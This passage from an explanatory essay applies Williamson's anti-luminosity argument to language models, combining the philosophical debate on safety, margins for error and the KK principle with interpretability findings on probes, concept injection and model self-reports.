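# Can a language model always know its own internal states? The anti-luminosity argument applied to AI

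## What luminosity is, and what a language model's internal states are

In epistemology, the study of knowledge, a condition is luminous if, roughly, anyone in it can always come to know that they are in it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson (1996) argued that almost no condition is luminous. He included even pain, which is a natural candidate because it seems odd that someone could be in pain, attend to how they feel, and still be unable to tell. He later gave the argument a central place in his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000).

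A similar question arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. When something is going on inside a model, can the model always tell? The question is difficult mostly because of the word "always". Researchers can measure much of what goes on inside a model while it works on a text, and they can also ask the model. *Looking Inward* (2024) gives a reason to hope that asking will work, since developers could use such an ability to build honest models that accurately report their beliefs and goals.

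### Conditions, cases and being in a position to know

A condition is something that either holds or doesn't hold of a subject, such as feeling cold, sitting down or having hands. A case is a subject at a time in a possible situation. A person at eight o'clock is one case, and the same person a minute later is another. The person as she would have been at that later minute if the heating had come on is a third. A condition is luminous when, in every case where it holds, the subject is in a position to know that it holds.

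Sitting down is not luminous. Merlo points out in *Privileged access without luminosity* that someone who is blindfolded and has taken a drug that dulls the sense of bodily position may be sitting with no way to find out. Feeling cold is a stronger candidate, and Williamson chose it because it seemed as likely to be luminous as any other condition. A person can be wrong about the temperature of the room, but it is hard to see how she could feel cold and be unable to tell that she does.

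Being in a position to know is weaker than knowing. A woman engrossed in a film may feel cold without noticing, and so without knowing it. She is still in a position to know, because nothing would stop her from knowing if she considered the question. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker adopts Williamson's rule that if someone is in a position to know something and has done what she can to settle the question, then she knows it.

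That rule gives a test for luminosity. If a condition holds, and the subject still does not know this after doing everything she can to decide whether it holds, then she was not in a position to know it, and the condition is not luminous. This is why the person in Williamson's example attends only to how cold she feels as she warms up over a morning, from freezing at dawn to hot at noon. Williamson argues that at some moment that morning she feels cold and cannot know it.

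The anti-luminosity argument doesn't apply to a few conditions. Srinivasan (2013) notes in *Are We Luminous?* that a condition that never holds is luminous by default, because there is no case in which it holds and goes unnoticed, and that a condition that always holds might be luminous too. Williamson calls luminous conditions, if there are any, "curiosities".

### Never being wrong, and usually being right

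Luminosity is different from infallibility, though people often confuse the two. Anyone in a luminous state can know that they are in it, so if feeling cold is luminous, a person who feels cold can know that she does. Infallibility is the inability to be wrong about one's own states, so a person who is infallible about feeling cold does feel cold whenever she believes she does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws much the same contrast between infallibility and "self-intimation", the idea that certain facts about ourselves cannot be true without our being conscious of them.

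Luminosity and infallibility can each occur without the other. Suppose a cautious person sits through the cold morning. She believes she is cold while she plainly is, and stops judging once it becomes doubtful. She never has a false belief about how she feels, but during the doubtful minutes she may feel cold without knowing it. Merlo uses this possibility to argue that infallibility is possible even if Williamson's conclusion is true. A nervous dental patient, on the other hand, might know he is in pain whenever he is, but sometimes also mistake the vibration of the drill for pain. As long as the cases where he makes this mistake are quite unlike cases of real pain, pain could be luminous for him even though his beliefs about it are fallible.

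Luminosity is a claim about every case, so being usually right does not establish it. If a model reported some state correctly 999 times in 1,000, the state would still not be luminous if the model could do nothing further to find out in the remaining case. Privileged access, which means having a better way of learning about one's own states than an outsider has, does not establish luminosity either. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a model introspects when it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than one available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less. A model could meet this standard and still miss some of its own states.

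### Gradual series

The cold morning is a gradual series, a chain of cases that starts where a condition holds and ends where it does not, with each case very similar to the next. The best-known gradual series involves a heap of sand. Removing one grain from a heap seems to leave a heap. If that is so at every step, then a single grain is a heap, which is absurd. Otherwise, removing one grain must at some point turn a heap into something that is not a heap, and Williamson (2016) remarks that this seems ridiculous too. He attributes the problem to the word "heap", which is vague and marks no clear boundary.

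The argument about feeling cold does not depend on vague words, because a change can be gradual even when the boundary it crosses is exact. If we replace "is a heap" with "contains at least 5,000 grains" and remove the grains one by one as before, the change is just as gradual, but the boundary now falls exactly between 5,000 grains and 4,999. Someone judging by eye still cannot tell those two piles apart, because her eyesight is not sharp enough, however precise the language is. So even when she correctly judges that the pile of 5,000 has at least 5,000 grains, it is hard to say that she knows it.

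The encyclopedia article *Self-Knowledge* separates two reasons a person may not know whether she feels cold. On some theories of vagueness, there is no fact about whether she feels cold in a borderline case, so there is nothing for her to know. She also cannot distinguish cases very near the borderline from cases on it, so she may stop knowing that she feels cold before she reaches the borderline.

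### What there is inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. For each token in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and updates it through a stack of layers. An activation is any number the network computes along the way. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next-token probabilities. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) examines OLMo 3 32B, a model with public weights that has 64 layers and a list of 5,120 numbers for each token.

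A single activation seldom means much alone. Concepts tend to correspond to directions, which are patterns across the whole list of activations. To find the direction for a word, Rubin and colleagues give the model the sentence "Here is a word:" followed by that word, average the activations over the word's tokens, subtract the same average for 99 other words, and rescale the result to length one. Multiplying any other list by this direction entry by entry and adding up the products gives one number, the strength of the concept in that list.

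Researchers can change activations as well as read them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses concept injection, which adds a concept's direction to the activations at a chosen strength and tests whether the model notices. In the notation of Rubin and colleagues, the list *h* becomes *h* + *αrv*, where *v* is the direction, *r* is the typical norm (vector length) of such a list at that layer, and *α* is the strength. At *α* = 4, the added vector is four times as long as a typical activation vector. The condition "carries an injection of strength 2 or more" therefore has an exact boundary, just as a cutoff at the 5,000th grain does.

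Researchers can find out what state a model is in from a probe or a report. A probe is a simple classifier that they train to detect some property from the model's activations. A report is what the model says about its own state. The two can disagree badly. Rubin and colleagues gave OLMo nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations at one of them and asked it which one. Early in training, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. In the released model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%.

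We cannot safely conclude from the early gap that the model failed to know something it plainly represented. The same kind of probe scored 37.2%, well above chance, on an untrained network with random weights, and there is little temptation to say that such a network represents anything to itself. The trained model also had no chance to think before answering, because the researchers took the highest-scoring of nine digits after a single pass through the layers. By the test above, a wrong answer under those conditions shows that the model did not know, but it does not yet show that the model was in no position to know.

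Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes between the information a system contains (which an examiner could in principle recover), the information that shapes its conclusions, and the information its judgments about itself can draw on. A probe establishes only that the system contains some information. For a state to be luminous, information that the system is in that state would have to reach its judgments about itself every time the state occurs.

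Most of a model's activity is non-luminous, and Williamson's argument is not needed to show this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that models keep a small set of representations they can report and reason with, amid a much larger volume of processing they cannot report. People likewise cannot report the activity of the motor circuits that keep them upright. Williamson's argument matters for the states that a model can usually report.

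### Four kinds of state

One such state is an active concept, meaning one whose direction is strongly present in the activations at a given moment. Researchers studying verbalizable representations used a tool that identifies the words an activation disposes a model to say, now or later. When they asked Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the tool picked up "halfway" and "done" along the way, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

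Confidence is another internal state. A model's probabilities measure it directly, and *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) checks what a model says when asked about language against the probabilities it assigns to strings of words. This kind of confidence also affects what a model does. Agolli cites experiments by Kumaran and colleagues in which a model's confidence in its answer predicted whether contrary advice would change it. The model changed its answer easily when its confidence was below a sharp threshold, but resisted changing it above that threshold.

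Stored facts are harder to identify. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a paraphrase of the same sentence with Hamburg, which makes it unclear what the model has stored. A model can also hold the right answer but regularly give the wrong one. Agolli reports that Orgad and colleagues compared two ways to separate one model's correct answers from its errors on one set of questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier using the model's activations scored 0.85, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74.

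The last kind of internal state is a disposition to act. *Looking Inward* tests these dispositions by asking a model to predict some property of its own response to a hypothetical prompt, then giving it that prompt.

The phrase "internal state" covers all four and carries no claim that the model has a mind.

### What it takes for a model to know

Access internalism, also called accessibilism, is the view that what justifies a belief must be available to the believer by reflection. If justification can fade gradually, Williamson's argument threatens this view too.

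Luminosity concerns knowledge, and whether a language model knows anything is in dispute. Fierro and colleagues restate five philosophical definitions of knowledge for models, and the philosophers and computer scientists they surveyed favoured different ones. Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *Introspective Machines* that models may be better at introspection than people. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that many tests of models rely on a "lightweight" account of introspection that leaves out what is essential to genuine introspection.

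The anti-luminosity argument doesn't depend on settling any of this, because it relies on one feature of knowledge, safety. Srinivasan illustrates it with a person who looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining, unaware that a prankster has put up a screen outside showing a film of rain. If the rain had just stopped, she would have believed the same thing and been wrong, so her belief is unsafe and she does not know that it is raining. A model's correct reports can fall short of knowledge in the same way. A model that guesses among nine sentences will name the right one about once in nine tries, but only by luck.

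As a working assumption, a model counts as knowing that it is in a state when its report of that state is safely correct, meaning that the report is true and there is no sufficiently similar case in which the model gives the same report and is wrong. This standard does not depend on how the model arrived at the report, which may matter a lot for other purposes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, insist on separating introspection from pattern matching on surface cues, and either could produce a safely correct report. This leniency does not weaken a negative argument, because a model whose reports are not safely correct lacks knowledge on any account that requires safety. The argument can leave open whether safe correctness is enough for knowledge.

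Philosophers have argued over Williamson's conclusion for thirty years, and researchers have run many experiments on what models can report about themselves, but no published work appears to apply that debate to those experiments. Agolli comes nearest, with the related question of whether an AI agent should give up a conclusion that its own self-assessment rejects. Applying the argument to models therefore requires combining the philosophy with the experimental results.

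## The case that almost no condition is luminous

In *Cognitive homelessness*, the paper where he first set out his argument, Williamson rejects an old and tempting idea in philosophy, that there is some realm where everything lies open to us. Descartes thought that his own mind was such a realm, and Wittgenstein extended the realm to everything of interest to philosophy. People drawn to this idea can accept that physics takes us well outside the realm, but they insist that not all our thinking could be like that, and that we must have a cognitive home somewhere.

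### The cold morning

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing. She warms up very slowly, and by noon she feels hot. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so whenever she is in a position to know that she feels cold, she knows it. She notices no change from one millisecond to the next. Her confidence that she feels cold gradually falls, and by noon she firmly believes she no longer feels cold.

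Now divide the morning into milliseconds. If dawn comes at six o'clock, there are 21.6 million steps between dawn and noon, and we can number the cases from 0 to 21,600,000. Srinivasan, following Berker, sets out four claims about such a series:

1. Luminosity: if the woman feels cold in a case, she knows in that case that she feels cold.
2. Margin for error: if she knows in one case that she feels cold, then she feels cold in the next case.
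3. She feels cold in case 0.
4. She does not feel cold in case 21,600,000.

Claims 3 and 4 describe only the morning. Luminosity normally guarantees only that someone is in a position to know, but this woman is already doing everything she can to settle the question, so if she is in a position to know, she knows.

The four claims cannot all be true. In case 0 she feels cold, so by luminosity she knows that she feels cold. By the margin-for-error premise, she therefore feels cold in case 1 too. The same two steps show that she feels cold in case 2, then in case 3, and so on through every later case. After 21.6 million rounds, we reach the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, when in fact she feels hot.

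Every round of the argument uses luminosity once and the margin-for-error premise once, so anyone who accepts the description of the morning has to reject one of them, and Williamson rejects luminosity.

We can also say where luminosity fails. A finite series that starts with her feeling cold and ends with her not feeling cold must contain a case where she feels cold followed immediately by one where she doesn't. The earlier of these is a boundary case, meaning one in which a condition holds although it fails in some very similar case. If she knew there that she felt cold, then by the margin-for-error premise she would still feel cold a millisecond later, which she doesn't. So in the boundary case she feels cold but doesn't know it, even though she is trying as hard as she can to tell.

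It follows that she is ignorant that she is cold for at least one millisecond. She may be ignorant for much longer, depending on how different two cases can be and still count as similar for the purposes of knowledge. But nothing here suggests that she is ignorant at dawn, when she is freezing and would still be cold in any case remotely like it.

### Where the margin-for-error premise comes from

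The next case, a millisecond later, matters only because it is an example of how things could easily have been. How she feels then does not causally affect what she knows now.

*A Remark on Luminosity* (Puczyłowski, 2014) quotes Williamson's own defence of the premise, which is based on confidence. Someone who knows that she feels cold must be reasonably confident of it, and her confidence must have a reliable basis. A millisecond later she is almost equally confident, on a similar basis. If she no longer feels cold, her later confidence is mistaken, and so the earlier basis was not reliable. This defence assumes that people have limited powers of discrimination.

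Srinivasan finds some of Williamson's ways of putting that thought close to question-begging, because a defender of luminosity can deny that our powers are limited when we turn them on our own feelings. Srinivasan therefore rebuilds the premise from a safety condition on knowledge and an assumption about how people's beliefs behave.

Weatherson (2004) argues in *Luminous Margins* that safety does not require a condition to hold in every very similar case for a person to know that it holds. That requirement would give the margin-for-error premise in a single step, but it is too strong. Suppose someone reads an accurate digital thermometer that shows 20.1 degrees. She can know that the temperature is above 20, even though it might very easily have been exactly 20, because the display would then have read differently and she would not have believed it was above 20.

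Belief-safety avoids this problem. It is the principle that a person knows something only if the same belief is true in all sufficiently similar cases in which they hold it. The thermometer reader meets this requirement, but the person at the window with the prankster's film of rain does not, because her belief could easily have been false.

However, as Berker pointed out, belief-safety alone does not yield the margin-for-error premise. Suppose the woman stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold. Then she has no false belief in the next case, so her belief in the boundary case may be safe. We cannot derive the premise by assuming that whoever believes she feels cold in one case also believes it in the next, because repeating that assumption 21.6 million times would imply, falsely, that she still believes at noon that she feels cold.

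Srinivasan closes the gap with a weaker assumption. If the woman believes in one case that she feels cold, then there is a sufficiently similar possible case in which she feels just as she does in the next case of the series and still believes that she feels cold. This is enough because belief-safety covers merely possible cases as well as actual ones. On the actual morning she may have dropped her belief at exactly the right instant, but she could easily have kept it a moment longer.

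Suppose that in case 500 she knows, and therefore believes, that she feels cold. Then there is a possible case, very similar to case 500, in which she believes that she feels cold while her feelings are exactly those of case 501. By belief-safety, her belief in that case must be true, so she feels cold there. Her feelings in case 501 are the same, so she feels cold in case 501 too. The same reasoning works for any other number, which establishes the margin-for-error premise.

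To support the claim that the possible case exists, Srinivasan appeals to the disposition premise, that a subject that believes something in one case has some disposition to believe it in very similar cases. She imagines looking at a jar of 1,000 marbles and coming to believe that there are a lot of marbles in it. She would be disposed to believe the same of a jar of 999 seen from the same distance and in the same light, even if she didn't form the belief on some particular occasion.

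To resist the argument, a defender of luminosity has to hold that in the first case where the woman isn't cold, she not only doesn't think she is cold but has no disposition to think so. Srinivasan considers this implausible for creatures like us, and says explicitly that her claim is an empirical one about us. A being with perfectly sharp dispositions is possible, and the argument would not apply to it. Whether the disposition premise is true of language models is also an empirical question.

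### How similar is similar?

The argument depends heavily on the word "similar", and nobody has a definition of it that is independent of knowledge. Williamson accepts this, and thinks that our judgments about which cases are similar and about who knows what depend on each other. So a defender of luminosity could say that the last cold case and the first case without cold are not similar in the relevant way, because the woman's belief is based on a feeling of cold in the first of these and on something else in the second.

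The philosopher Stewart Cohen complains that this makes the argument circular, since we would need to accept the margin-for-error premise before we could judge the two cases similar. Srinivasan partly agrees, but replies that the circularity is vicious only for someone already willing to deny that two moments a millisecond apart, with almost the same feeling in each, are similar. That seems fair, though it means the argument shows what a defender of luminosity would have to deny without strictly refuting luminosity. Srinivasan herself says it will not persuade a dogmatic opponent.

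Vanrie (2020), in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument*, argues that the version of the argument using the coarser safety condition tacitly assumes that sufficient similarity is transitive, so that if A is similar enough to B, and B to C, then A is similar enough to C. This is false, as any gradual series shows. In case 501, the woman is disposed to believe that she feels cold, so she would believe it in some possible case close to case 501. But whether she knows in case 500 that she feels cold depends on possible cases close to case 500, and a case just close enough to 501 might be slightly too far from 500.

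The derivation therefore works only if her disposition shows itself well within the range that safety covers. This is an extra assumption, though it seems modest when the steps are a millisecond long and the differences in feeling are correspondingly tiny. Vanrie argues that some natural ways to repair the derivation fail.

### Confidence just short of belief

The derivation from belief-safety has a larger gap. Some philosophers think that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are constitutively linked, so that someone who is paying attention has the feeling if and only if she has the belief. If they are right, the woman could not feel as she does in the first case where she does not feel cold and still believe that she feels cold. Williamson's second defence of the margin-for-error premise, which uses degrees of confidence, is meant to work even if they are right.

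He uses "confidence" to mean how ready a person is to rely on a claim as a premise when deciding what to do, rather than the odds at which they would bet on it. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, separates the two with the case of Lottie, who holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She knows that her ticket's chance of losing is 0.9999 and bets accordingly, but she cautiously forms no belief about whether it will lose. When her ticket wins, she has not been mistaken about anything, because she relied in her reasoning on the true premise that it had a 0.9999 chance of losing, and not on the premise that it would lose.

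So a person can assign a claim a probability of 0.9999 and not be at all ready to rely on it. Williamson uses a similar example, with infinitely many coin tosses, to argue that even a probability of 1 is not enough for belief. Readiness to rely on a claim has its own degrees, and it can shrink as the stakes rise. It does not require words, since animals and small children also act on what they take to be true. Because probability and readiness to rely can differ, the probability a language model assigns to a sentence is not automatically its confidence, in the sense of its readiness to rely on that sentence.

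Confidence-safety is the principle that a person knows something only if there is no sufficiently similar case in which she is nearly as confident and wrong. Srinivasan motivates it with the example of Mirra, who sees two rows of what look like barns in the distance, one behind the other. The front row is real and the back row is fake. Mirra counts as believing something outright when her confidence reaches 70%. She is 70% confident that the front row is a row of barns, so she believes it. She is 69% confident that the back row is too, so she doesn't believe that.

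Mirra satisfies belief-safety because in situations like this she reliably believes only what is true. Yet it seems wrong to say she knows the buildings in the front row are barns when she is almost as sure that the fakes behind them are barns.

This intuition is weaker than the one about the projected rain, and Srinivasan says only that ascribing knowledge to Mirra would be "somewhat odd". But she also supports it with a point about the nature of confidence. Someone who falls just short of believing a claim still has some tendency to rely on it. If they had to make several independent decisions that depended on the claim, we could expect them to treat it as true in some of them. Being that close to acting on a falsehood seems to count against knowledge in much the same way as being close to believing one.

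The rest of the derivation is the same as before, except that a premise about confidence replaces the one about belief. If the woman has a certain degree of confidence in one case that she feels cold, then there is a sufficiently similar possible case in which her feelings are those of the next case and her confidence is at most slightly lower. Srinivasan supports this with a graded form of the disposition premise, which says that people are disposed to have similar confidence in similar situations. Suppose the woman knows in case 500 that she feels cold. In the possible case with the feelings of case 501, she is nearly as confident. Confidence-safety requires her to be right there, so she feels cold in that case and therefore also in case 501, where her feelings are the same.

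A constitutive link between feeling cold and believing that one feels cold doesn't block this argument. Suppose her confidence that she feels cold falls evenly from 100% at dawn to zero at noon, so that it drops by less than five millionths of a percentage point each millisecond. Suppose also that she believes she feels cold exactly when her confidence is at least 70%, and that, necessarily, she feels cold exactly when she believes she does. Her belief could then never be false. But in the last case where she feels cold, her confidence is exactly 70%. A millisecond later it is only slightly lower, although she no longer feels cold. By confidence-safety, she therefore does not know in the last cold case that she feels cold.

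Critics answer that someone whose confidence exactly matched her feelings would be as reliable as anyone could be, so a principle that denies her knowledge must be too strict. Srinivasan rejects this but concedes that a different pattern of confidence would be compatible with luminosity. If the woman's confidence dropped abruptly at the exact point where she stopped feeling cold, and did the same in all very similar cases, she could know that she felt cold up to the last millisecond. Berker himself remarks that physical systems rarely behave so discontinuously.

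### Is it only the paradox of the heap?

The chain from dawn to noon looks a lot like the paradox of the heap, or sorites. In the paradoxical version, she feels cold at dawn, and if she feels cold at one millisecond, she feels cold at the next, so she feels cold at noon. We conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning, not that feeling cold is a strange condition.

The philosopher Wai-hung Wong (2008) objected that Williamson's argument is really just this paradox. As Puczyłowski explains, Wong noticed that the margin-for-error premise follows from two simpler claims. One is that whatever a person knows is true. The other is the paradoxical premise that someone who feels cold at one millisecond also feels cold at the next. If she knows she feels cold, then by the first claim she does feel cold, and by the second she still feels cold a millisecond later. If the margin-for-error premise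 rests on these two claims, Williamson has only restated a familiar paradox, and we need not give up luminosity.

Srinivasan replies that Wong mistakes one way of deriving the premise for the only way. Neither of Srinivasan's derivations uses the claim that being cold at one millisecond guarantees being cold at the next. Wong also observes that Williamson probably rejects that claim, because he holds that vague words have sharp boundaries whose location we don't know. This doesn't seem to be a problem for Williamson, since he presumably isn't relying on a claim he rejects.

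The two premises also work differently in an argument. Weatherson reports Williamson's point that "knows" appears only in the first half of the margin-for-error premise. The premise therefore takes us from knowing that we feel cold in case 0 to feeling cold in case 1, but no further. We need luminosity to get from feeling cold in case 1 to knowing that we do, so we can blame luminosity for the argument's false conclusion. The heap argument uses no second principle that we could blame instead.

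The difference is easier to see when the condition has a sharp boundary, as with the pile of exactly 5,000 grains. Srinivasan imagines a condition that someone is in if and only if she experiences at least 100 units of some feeling, and supposes that she experiences exactly 100. The paradoxical premise is plainly false here, since a slight drop from 100 units takes her out of the condition. But the margin-for-error premise is as plausible as before, because someone at exactly 100 units who judges that she has at least 100 would be disposed to judge the same if she had very slightly less.

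Puczyłowski applies the same test and reaches the opposite conclusion. He describes someone watching a burning candle to see whether it is still taller than half its original length. That boundary is exact, and he thinks the margin-for-error premise is the one to reject in this case, since an attentive watcher with accurate instruments could know that the candle was over half its length a millisecond before it no longer was.

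He may well be right about that watcher, but that is because her instruments remove any disposition to misjudge the candle a millisecond later, which makes the disposition premise false for her. If she had to judge by eye, she would keep that disposition, and the margin-for-error premise would be true of her again. The boundary is equally sharp in both versions, so the vagueness of words cannot explain the difference.

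Vagueness could also matter if there is a stretch of the morning during which it is neither true nor false that the woman feels cold. Jonathan Vogel (2010) proposes that safety should exclude only nearby beliefs that are false. Then she could know that she feels cold right up to the last case where it is definitely true, because in the cases just after it her belief would not be false. Srinivasan answers with one of Vogel's own examples. An urn contains some perfectly red chips and some that are borderline red. Someone believes that the chip drawn from it will be red before she sees it, and it turns out to be perfectly red. Vogel agrees that she did not know this. But at worst, the chip could easily have been a borderline one, which would have made her belief neither true nor false. So a nearby belief that is neither true nor false can be enough to prevent knowledge.

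Berker suspects that even Srinivasan's weaker premise about possible cases has an absurd consequence. Repeatedly applying premises of that kind leads to a possible being who feels extremely hot while believing that she feels cold, and he doubts that any such being could exist. Srinivasan thinks one could, for instance after prolonged psychological priming or under the influence of a philosophical theory that made her distrust her own inclinations. And since similarity is not transitive, a long chain of similar cases can end in a case very unlike the first. The possibility of such a bizarre case does not undermine what an ordinary person knows at dawn.

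Philosophers of vagueness still treat the anti-luminosity argument and the heap paradox as related. In a review of Kit Fine's work on vagueness, Williamson mentions that Fine applies his account to several versions of the heap paradox and to the anti-luminosity argument.

### Which conditions escape

The argument about feeling cold also applies to a pain that slowly fades or a desire that wears off over an afternoon. Srinivasan (2013) states in *The Fragile Estate* that the argument covers every non-trivial condition, meaning one that sometimes but not always holds, and that comes in degrees. If the argument is sound, people are not always in a position to know what evidence they have, what they ought to do, or whether two of their words have the same meaning.

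The exceptions are conditions for which no one can construct a suitable series, such as those that always hold or never hold. Even a condition that always holds may be luminous only when the subject thinks of it in the right way. For example, every necessary truth gives a condition that always holds, but a person could encounter one as an unproved theorem and not know that it was true.

Williamson's argument also doesn't apply directly to eternal conditions, which hold at every time if they hold at any. For example, if it rains in Oxford on a certain date, the condition that it rains there on that date holds at every moment in history, so it can't gradually stop holding over a morning. But few people would think this condition luminous anyway, and Srinivasan notes that Williamson hints at a separate argument against the luminosity of such conditions.

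### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Many philosophers have thought that knowing is itself a luminous condition. They accept what is often called the KK principle, that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. Williamson has a separate argument against this principle. Sharon and Spectre (2008) explain the argument in detail in *Mr. Magoo's Mistake* before criticising it.

The short-sighted Mr Magoo looks out of his window at a distant tree. It is 666 inches tall, or about 17 metres, though he doesn't know that. He can see well enough to know that the tree is not 60 or 6,000 inches tall, but nowhere near well enough to tell its height to the nearest inch. He also knows this about his eyesight. So for any whole number of inches, he knows that if he knows the tree is not exactly that height, then it is not one inch taller than that either. If it were, he could not have told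 the two heights apart.

Suppose that the KK principle is true, and that Magoo knows the logical consequences of what he knows. He can see that the tree is not 3 inches tall. By KK, he knows that he knows this. From that and what he knows about his eyesight, he concludes that the tree is not 4 inches tall. By KK, he knows that he knows this too, so he can conclude that the tree is not 5 inches tall. Repeating this reasoning one inch at a time, he comes to know that the tree is not 666 inches tall. But it is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know what is false. Williamson concludes that we should give up the KK principle.

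Sharon and Spectre instead argue that what Magoo knows about his eyesight concerns only what he can tell by looking. He knows by looking that the tree is not 3 inches tall, and that entitles him to conclude that it is not 4. But this new knowledge comes partly from inference, so a principle about looking does not apply to it. The reasoning stops after one step, and there is no contradiction. Widening the principle to cover whatever Magoo works out from what he sees could rescue the argument, but Sharon and Spectre regard that as an artificial fix. They argue that the limits of his eyesight give no reason to accept the wider principle.

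Their objection is a good one against the argument as Williamson states it, but there are other routes to the same conclusion. In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) recalls that he came to the subject through puzzles about things we cannot tell apart, such as a long row of rods in which neighbours look the same length but the first and last obviously differ. These limits on what we can tell apart led him to the idea that knowledge needs a margin for error, and from there to the failure of the KK principle. He noticed only later that the argument extended to a very wide range of other conditions.

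A simple model of the tree shows how a margin can produce that failure. Suppose that Magoo's judgments of height have a margin of 100 inches, so that for all he knows, the tree could be any height within 100 inches of its real height. The tree is 666 inches tall, so he can rule out anything above 766, and he therefore knows that it is not 800. But for all he knows, it is 760. If it were 760, he could not rule out heights up to 860, so he would not know that it wasn't 800. Magoo therefore knows that the tree is not 800 inches tall, but he does not know that he knows it.

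This model needs no chain of inferences, but it assumes that one margin applies to everything Magoo knows about the height, however he came to know it. Sharon and Spectre would presumably object to that. The general argument avoids this assumption because it can start from the cold morning instead of the tree. The woman knows at dawn that she feels cold, and she gradually loses that knowledge by noon. If her beliefs about what she knows are subject to safety and to the disposition premise, as her beliefs about her feelings were, then there is a last stretch in which she knows that she feels cold but isn't in a position to know that she knows it. As she warms up, she first loses the knowledge that she knows, then the knowledge that she feels cold, and finally the feeling itself.

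## The case that some mental states are luminous after all

The argument about the cold morning assumes that a person's belief about how she feels could outlast the feeling, if only by a millisecond. Beliefs about the outside world plainly can outlast the facts they are about. Berker imagines someone who attends all morning to whether the air outside is below a certain temperature. If she stopped believing that it was below that temperature the moment this became false, that would be luck. Her sense of temperature is too imprecise to track the air that closely, so she could easily have held the belief a little longer.

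Defenders of luminosity think a feeling and the belief that one has it are much more closely connected than an object and someone's view of it. So when someone stops believing that she feels cold just as she stops feeling cold, they don't think the timing is an accident. It would be an accident if we learned about our feelings through a kind of inner eyesight, which would presumably be as blurry as ordinary eyesight, but few defenders think self-knowledge works that way.

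### The constitutive link

Berker states a weak version of the idea, on which someone who has considered as carefully as she can whether she feels cold, and believes that she does, is always right. A constitutive link between the belief and the feeling would explain this, because one would partly consist in the other, and so the belief could not occur without the feeling.

Suppose the woman last feels cold in case 9,000,000, at half past eight. According to the margin-for-error premise, she can't know then that she feels cold, because a millisecond later she doesn't. Srinivasan's derivation supports this step with a possible case very similar to case 9,000,000, in which she has exactly the feelings of case 9,000,001 but still believes that she feels cold. If the constitutive link is real, there is no such case. Anyone with those feelings does not feel cold, so if she is paying full attention,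 she does not believe that she does.

The link causes a problem for Williamson's argument only at the step around half past eight. Before then, she feels cold in both neighbouring cases, so she makes no mistake in the possible case. Afterwards, she doesn't believe that she feels cold, so there is no belief to carry forward. But the argument fails unless every step works, and this is the step where luminosity was supposed to fail. A defender of luminosity can still accept belief-safety, the principle that knowledge excludes nearby false beliefs, and add that there are no nearby false beliefs about one's own feelings.

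Berker's weak version says only that an attentive person who believes she feels cold is always right. This claim of infallibility blocks the anti-luminosity argument, but it doesn't show that feeling cold is luminous. To show that, a defender also needs the claim that an attentive person who feels cold always believes she does. The version Srinivasan discusses includes both claims.

To support the first half, Berker draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Ernest Sosa, in which demons give a man experiences that clash wildly with his beliefs. The man believes he has a splitting headache when he has none, and believes he is looking at a black cube of coal when his experience is of a round white snowball. Sosa thought that such a man was possible and that something was wrong with his beliefs. Berker thinks such a man is impossible, because a creature whose beliefs and experiences clashed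 this much would not count as having beliefs and experiences at all.

That may be right, but it supports a much looser connection than the argument requires. Even if no one could be wrong about everything they feel, someone might still be wrong for a millisecond about whether a mild chill counts as feeling cold. Berker concedes this, and leaves open whether the connection is tight enough to block Williamson's argument. His objection is that people who think feeling cold is luminous usually think so because they already believe in a tight connection, so an argument that simply assumes there isn't one begs the question against them.

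Srinivasan thinks Berker has the history backwards, because philosophers have often adopted constitutive accounts of self-knowledge to vindicate luminosity. If so, the popularity of those accounts is not independent evidence for luminosity. The accounts might have other merits, but a defender would have to show what they are.

Berker's complaint has more force for conditions other than feelings. Even if Williamson could refute the link for feeling cold, he would have to refute a similar one for each further condition, including the condition that it is rational to believe some claim. Many philosophers find it plausible that someone who has reflected as well as possible cannot be wrong about what it is rational for her to believe, and for them this is the point in dispute.

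### A feeling that is also a belief

Weatherson describes how the link could work in a brain. In his example, Mr Davis wakes up feeling cold and gradually warms as the sun reaches his apartment. A single brain state is both his feeling of cold and his belief that he feels cold. When the feeling stops, the belief either stops too or becomes the true belief that he does not feel cold, so he is not left with a false belief.

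Mr Davis also has ordinary beliefs about his feelings, which he forms by a sort of inner perception and stores in another part of his brain. These beliefs can be false, and Weatherson grants that Williamson's argument may show that they are not knowledge near the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold. But Mr Davis needs only one way of knowing that he feels cold for feeling cold to be luminous, and the belief that is identical to the feeling seems to provide it.

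One may doubt that a raw feeling can be a belief. Beliefs seem to have parts that we can recombine, as when we move from believing that Ann is taller than Bob to wondering whether Bob is taller than Ann, and a chill has no such parts. Weatherson answers that the concept of belief doesn't require every belief to have this structure. As a fallback, he suggests that Mr Davis may have a thought of the form "I feel ___", where the feeling itself fills the blank and acts as its own name. Mr Davis could not have that thought without the feeling. If a description filled the blank instead, the thought could be false, because he could misdescribe what he feels.

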